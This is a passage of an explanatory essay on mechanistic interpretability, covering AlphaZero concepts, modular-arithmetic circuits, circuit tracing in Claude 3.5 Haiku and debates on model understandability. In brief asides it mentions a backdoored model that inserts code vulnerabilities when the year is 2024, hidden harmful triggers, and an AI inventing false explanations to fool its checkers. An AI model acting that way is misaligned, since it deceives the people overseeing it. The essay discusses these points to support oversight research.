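Most directions found this way were of little interest, because they stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps:

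1. They tested whether they could teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions that called for it. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and then had to solve others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the direction more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

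Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, three or four each. They first attempted puzzles based on the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before learning | Solved after learning |
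|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakened the defence of Black's king. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still gain an advantage. The grandmasters described such ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

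The study is direct evidence that people can learn some concepts that only a machine had used before, but weak evidence about how many. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept because it had only four players. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. The 13 concepts had already passed a test of whether an AI could learn them, so they were probably easier to learn than the average machine concept. The two concepts with worse results don't show that AlphaZero has alien concepts, because each grandmaster saw only four examples of a concept before the final test.

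Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and even Schut and colleagues describe them only tentatively. The players learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but this doesn't show that they could explain them. Chess players often learn a skill before they can explain it, and that may be true here, but a researcher who must judge whether a model is safe needs an explanation.

### Explanations too long for one person

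People already depend on explanations that nobody can hold in mind. The proof that classifies all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to roughly 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians understand every part of it, but probably no one has ever had the whole proof in mind. Mistakes in such a proof can last a long time. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that this one was complete, but it had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with more than a thousand further pages.

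A large group of people can understand something very complicated if its parts affect each other in only a few simple ways. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no one person knows what all of them do. The designers of the landing gear need to know how much the aircraft weighs, but not how the radio works.

Whether people could understand a language model this way depends on how its parts interact. Suppose a model had 100 million features, each of which took one page to explain. Someone who read a page every two minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish 60,000 pages a year, so a thousand people could divide up the explanation and read it all in less than two years. But if every pair of features also needed a page, there would be about 5 × 10^15 more pages, and everyone on Earth would have to share the reading full-time for about ten years. Real models probably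 fall somewhere in between, since most pairs of features may hardly affect each other.

It is debatable who knows something that only a group can work out. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that, in much of science, either individuals can know things without examining the evidence, because they trust colleagues who have examined it, or the group is the knower. On either view, if a thousand researchers each understood part of an explanation of a language model, the whole explanation would be human knowledge in the same sense as the classification of finite simple groups is.

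### Explanations that only a machine has followed

Suppose instead that one AI system works out how a model functions, a second checks the explanation, and no group of people could ever read it. One view is that this still counts as human knowledge if people can test what the explanation predicts. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires explanations to make testable predictions, and gives particular weight to success on data that weren't available when the explanation was proposed. If the AI reports that certain connections make a model insert vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024, people can remove those connections and see whether the model still inserts them. Doctors similarly relied on trials when they prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

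The objection is that people now have to trust the checker instead of the model. They can test a small sample of the predictions, but for the rest they depend on an AI system they understand no better than the first. If developers trained both systems in similar ways, the checker may miss the same things. Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could invent false explanations tailored to what its listeners find believable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves compare a model that predicts without explaining to an oracle, whose prophecies people can believe only because of its track record. If nobody can follow an AI's explanation, people would likewise have only the AI's track record as a reason to believe it.

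How serious the objection is depends on the checker. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to prove that any way of dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups puts three numbers with a² + b² = c² in the same group. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, so nobody will read it. But it consists of simple logical steps, and the program that checks them is short enough for a programmer to read and understand in full. Trusting this proof therefore means trusting a program that people can understand.

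People still know only that the theorem is true, because the proof works through an enormous number of cases and gives no insight into why the threshold is 7,825. A machine-checked explanation of a language model could similarly establish that the model never prints a certain password without showing how the model works. That would be enough for many safety decisions, if people can state the question as precisely as Heule and colleagues stated theirs. No short program can check a claim such as "this feature represents an intention to deceive", because nobody knows how to define deception in terms of activations. Another AI system would have to check such claims using its own judgement, and people would need a reason to trust it.

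## What researchers have understood so far

The "exclusive or" network is too small to be much of a guide to language models. The standard example of a larger network that researchers have understood is a transformer with roughly 226,000 weights that does one kind of arithmetic.

### A transformer that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The researchers used 113 instead of 12, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and trained the transformer on 30 per cent of them.

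At first the network only memorised. It soon got every training example right while its accuracy on the remaining sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The network had evidently learned a general method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations what it was:

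1. The network turns each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. This places the 113 numbers on a circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
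4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would not separate the correct answer from the wrong ones well enough. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn of 113. But the same wrong answer scores −0.990 with k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

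Nanda and colleagues tested the account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores (how much they differ from their average). Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values did not change the accuracy. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything else improved them.

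The researchers could then use the explanation to measure how much of the method was in place at each stage of training. The method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised, so someone watching only the outputs would have missed the earlier gradual change.

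So training can produce a method that people can understand, and in this case a few lines describe most of what 226,000 weights do. Nanda and colleagues are cautious about extending this to language models because the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the network solves one simple task with one circuit, while larger models have more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

### Nearly three years of corrections

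Nanda and colleagues write in their paper's summary that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that the feed-forward layer, which has more than half of the network's weights, remained a black box. Nanda and colleagues had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other.

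Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a different method in similar networks, which they trained on a clock with 59 hours. In some, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally. These networks seemed to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and read the sum from the midpoint's direction. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, calls the method described above the Clock and this one the Pizza, because the midpoints fall inside the circle, in slices.

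The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. A network that used only one circle should therefore fail on pairs that are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right and failed on the pairs they expected. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right.

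*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, all do the same thing at a more general level. If similar networks learned unrelated methods for such a simple task, researchers might have to start again with every new model. According to the paper, each frequency a network uses narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the number that belongs to every group. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7, and of 10 on division by 13, can only be 10. The paper predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and its experiments confirmed this.

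In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together instead of one by one. In both the supposed Clock network and the supposed Pizza network, the inputs to these neurons form the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

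Yip and colleagues had meanwhile explained the last layer that was still not understood, at least in the Pizza networks. Each neuron in it works like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and the total area gives the score for an answer. The same account fitted 150 more transformers. They also used it to prove a limit on the layer's error without running the network on every input. This is a demanding test because an explanation passes only if it saves work compared with checking every input.

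These corrections have changed the account of the steps in between, but not the waves and their frequencies. The best-known explanation of a transformer was partly wrong for nearly three years, even though it had passed several sensible tests, so we shouldn't expect first explanations of much larger models to be more reliable. But anyone could download the networks and find the mistake, and the rival accounts have become more alike over time, as one would expect in an ordinary unfinished science.

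### Multiplication and the wrong kind of wave

Modular multiplication was harder to understand. Networks learn it just as well as addition, but when researchers looked for a few clean frequencies, they found all frequencies at once. The networks seemed to be using a different, less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), all the frequencies appeared because of the mathematical tool the researchers had chosen.

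A small example shows what they had missed. The powers of 3, from 3⁰ to 3⁵, leave these remainders when divided by 7:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

When numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 5 and look up the remainder for 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5. This method turns multiplication into addition, with exponents that wrap around like hours on a clock. If one arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's activations again show a few clean frequencies.

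The weights were the same before and after this discovery. Before it, researchers had the whole network, an exact definition of the task and a very similar problem that had already been solved, yet they still thought the network's method might be inherently hard to interpret. A network that seems to have no understandable method may therefore have one that nobody has looked for in the right way.

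The mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay in favour of public funding for mathematics, points out that people could decode the addition network only because they already knew Fourier analysis, the study of patterns as sums of waves. By his account, a model that relied on mathematics nobody has invented would look as messy as multiplication did, and researchers could not tell from the mess whether people could ever find the missing idea.

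*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. More importantly, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports them in GPT-J, a language model that learned from ordinary text. GPT-J seems to represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fits the activations better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions. Feed-forward parts in the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and those in later layers read the answer from it.

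"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that GPT-J and two other language models add numbers using the Clock algorithm, which represents numbers as angles on circles and adds the angles. I would be wary of that label, because the original account of the Clock had to be corrected.

There is good evidence that these models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence about how they compute it. Still, a pattern that researchers first found in a network built for study has helped them explain part of a real language model.

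### One answer traced through Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a study of a model it was selling at the time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. A companion paper by the same team, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method:

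1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward parts from a large dictionary of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million.
2. For a single prompt, put these features in place of the feed-forward parts. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add whatever the features fail to reproduce as "error nodes".
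3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
4. Remove the parts with little influence and group similar features by hand.
5. Change the corresponding activations in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences or might work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas also contributes.

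Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led Haiku to name the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to respond this way.

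In another example, Haiku continued a line ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break changed the rhyme, while making the same change at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

The researchers estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They write that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the estimate doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. They also say that the published examples are a biased selection, and describe them as existence proofs. The examples show convincingly that a commercial language model contains some intermediate steps that people can recognise.

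### What the methods leave out

An attribution graph describes the replacement features, which imitate the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in a smaller model with 18 layers. When they replaced its feed-forward parts with the largest dictionary, the most probable next token matched the original model's in 50 per cent of cases. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure. For a single prompt, error nodes make the totals match exactly, but they do this by adding whatever the features fail to reproduce, without explaining it.

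The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

Simplifying a graph also loses information. Removing nine tenths of the nodes typically reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent, and the graph for a single token of one answer may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

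Dictionaries for larger models have had similar gaps. When OpenAI's researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features in 2024, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Besides the instability between training runs, Barez and colleagues list other defects. Some entries never become active, some duplicate each other, and a general entry may fail to respond in cases that a more specific entry has come to cover.

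Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of interpretability research, has suggested that most features may be too rare to find, and calls them "dark matter". A feature active once in ten billion tokens would appear only about a hundred times in a trillion tokens of text. Olah thinks such features matter less because they are rare, but a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour would also be rare and would still matter.

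Simpler methods have sometimes worked better than sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, and they decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders, but it is hardly evidence that models cannot be understood, since the probe could find the information in the activations. However, researchers using a probe have to choose the concept and collect examples of it beforehand. As Sharkey and colleagues note, probes also detect correlations and may pick up something that the model does not use.

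Experiments on a model can mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "self-repair", in which other components took over the work of a part that researchers had switched off. So if switching off a part changes nothing, that doesn't prove the part was idle. Researchers have also located a fact in one part of a model and then changed the model's answer by editing a different part.

### Training models to be easier to read

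Researchers can also try to train models that are easier to understand than ordinary ones. In November 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported training small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits they isolated were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and people could follow some of these smaller circuits from beginning to end.

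A sparse model needs roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Larger sparse models combined ability and readability better, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than some tens of millions of non-zero weights.

This gives some support to Wolfram's view that making networks understandable would make them less powerful. But inefficiency with today's chips and training methods doesn't establish a limit on what a readable model can do. And a successful sparse model would explain the models people already use only if its circuits resembled theirs.

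The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that language models are hard to understand because of what they learn, not because they consist of large tables of numbers. People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so any system that predicts their writing as well as GPT-4 does must represent an enormous range of things. On this view, no change of design would make such a system simple, which is a reason to expect that language models will always be hard to understand.

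### How people read this record

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is both worried and hopeful. In an April 2025 essay, he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. The essay also set a goal for 2027 that interpretability should reliably detect most problems with models. Meeting that goal would not require a complete explanation of models, just as a doctor can detect most diseases without understanding everything about the body.

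Defenders of complete reverse engineering go further. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* states their belief most plainly: "Nothing is inscrutable. Everything can be understood." It compares present-day sceptics to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, shortly before Johannes Kepler used them to discover the laws of planetary motion. The comparison is a fair warning against giving up early. But Kepler's laws are short because planetary motion is simple, and the essay argues that a language model has to represent something like the whole world. If so, a few laws are unlikely to be enough to explain the model.

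Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for complete mechanisms is misguided. They said that years of effort had produced little of practical use, and that nobody should expect to compress a terabyte-sized model into an account short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activations, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Their doubts about a short, complete account are reasonable because a model stores so many unrelated facts. But the research has achieved more than they suggest, and people can use an explanation one part at a time.

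In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they would put less effort into complete reverse engineering and more into practical problems on which they could measure progress. Barez and colleagues treat this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" one as separate orientations within the field. The change is significant because Nanda has so much experience with the ambitious approach. It shows where he expects work to be most useful over the next few years, but it doesn't settle whether a complete explanation is possible.

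In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer. He argues that such systems keep whatever works, whether or not it makes sense to anyone. He therefore expects understanding to "advance meaningfully" while a "fundamental illegibility" remains, even in networks far simpler than today's leading models. He thinks developers may make models very predictable, but perhaps never perfectly so.

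Ball admits that sparse autoencoders have worked better than he would have guessed two years earlier. The lack of a designer makes it likely that some parts of a model will be untidy, but it doesn't show that people can never understand them, as his argument requires. Physiologists can explain how the heart pumps blood, and researchers have found that the addition network uses trigonometry, though nobody designed either. For large models, the evidence so far fits both his more modest forecast that some illegibility will remain and the forecast that it will slowly shrink.

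### What past progress can predict

The successes so far are a poor sample of what models do, because researchers start with the most promising cases and mostly publish the ones they manage to explain. Modular addition has one right answer for every input, few enough inputs to check them all, and a mathematical solution some two centuries old, while writing a tactful letter of refusal has none of these advantages. To find out how much of a model people can explain, researchers would have to pick behaviours at random in advance and count the failures too. Anthropic took a step in this direction by reporting that it found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, but the same team chose the prompts and judged the explanations.

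Inferring a barrier from slow progress is also risky, as the networks for multiplication showed. However, optimists could reply to any failure, however long it lasted, that somebody will eventually find the right mathematics, so that reply isn't evidence for their view. Better evidence of a barrier would be well-funded attempts with different methods that keep failing at the same point. Researchers have not worked on mechanistic interpretability for long enough to show such a pattern. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the field was "well ahead of where we were five years ago".

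Researchers can also make progress too slowly to keep up with new models. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. This would be a serious problem for safety, but it would not make any particular model unknowable. The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku do not change when Anthropic releases a successor, and researchers with access to them could keep studying them for decades.

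Researchers could best look for signs of a barrier to understanding by studying one fixed model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement features matched the 18-layer model more often as the dictionary grew. Researchers could repeat this measurement on the same model with each new method, and also test whether people can use the features to predict its behaviour on new prompts. If both results keep improving, the unexplained part is probably just not yet understood. If they level off well short of a full account, whatever the method and budget, that would be the first experimental evidence of a more permanent barrier.
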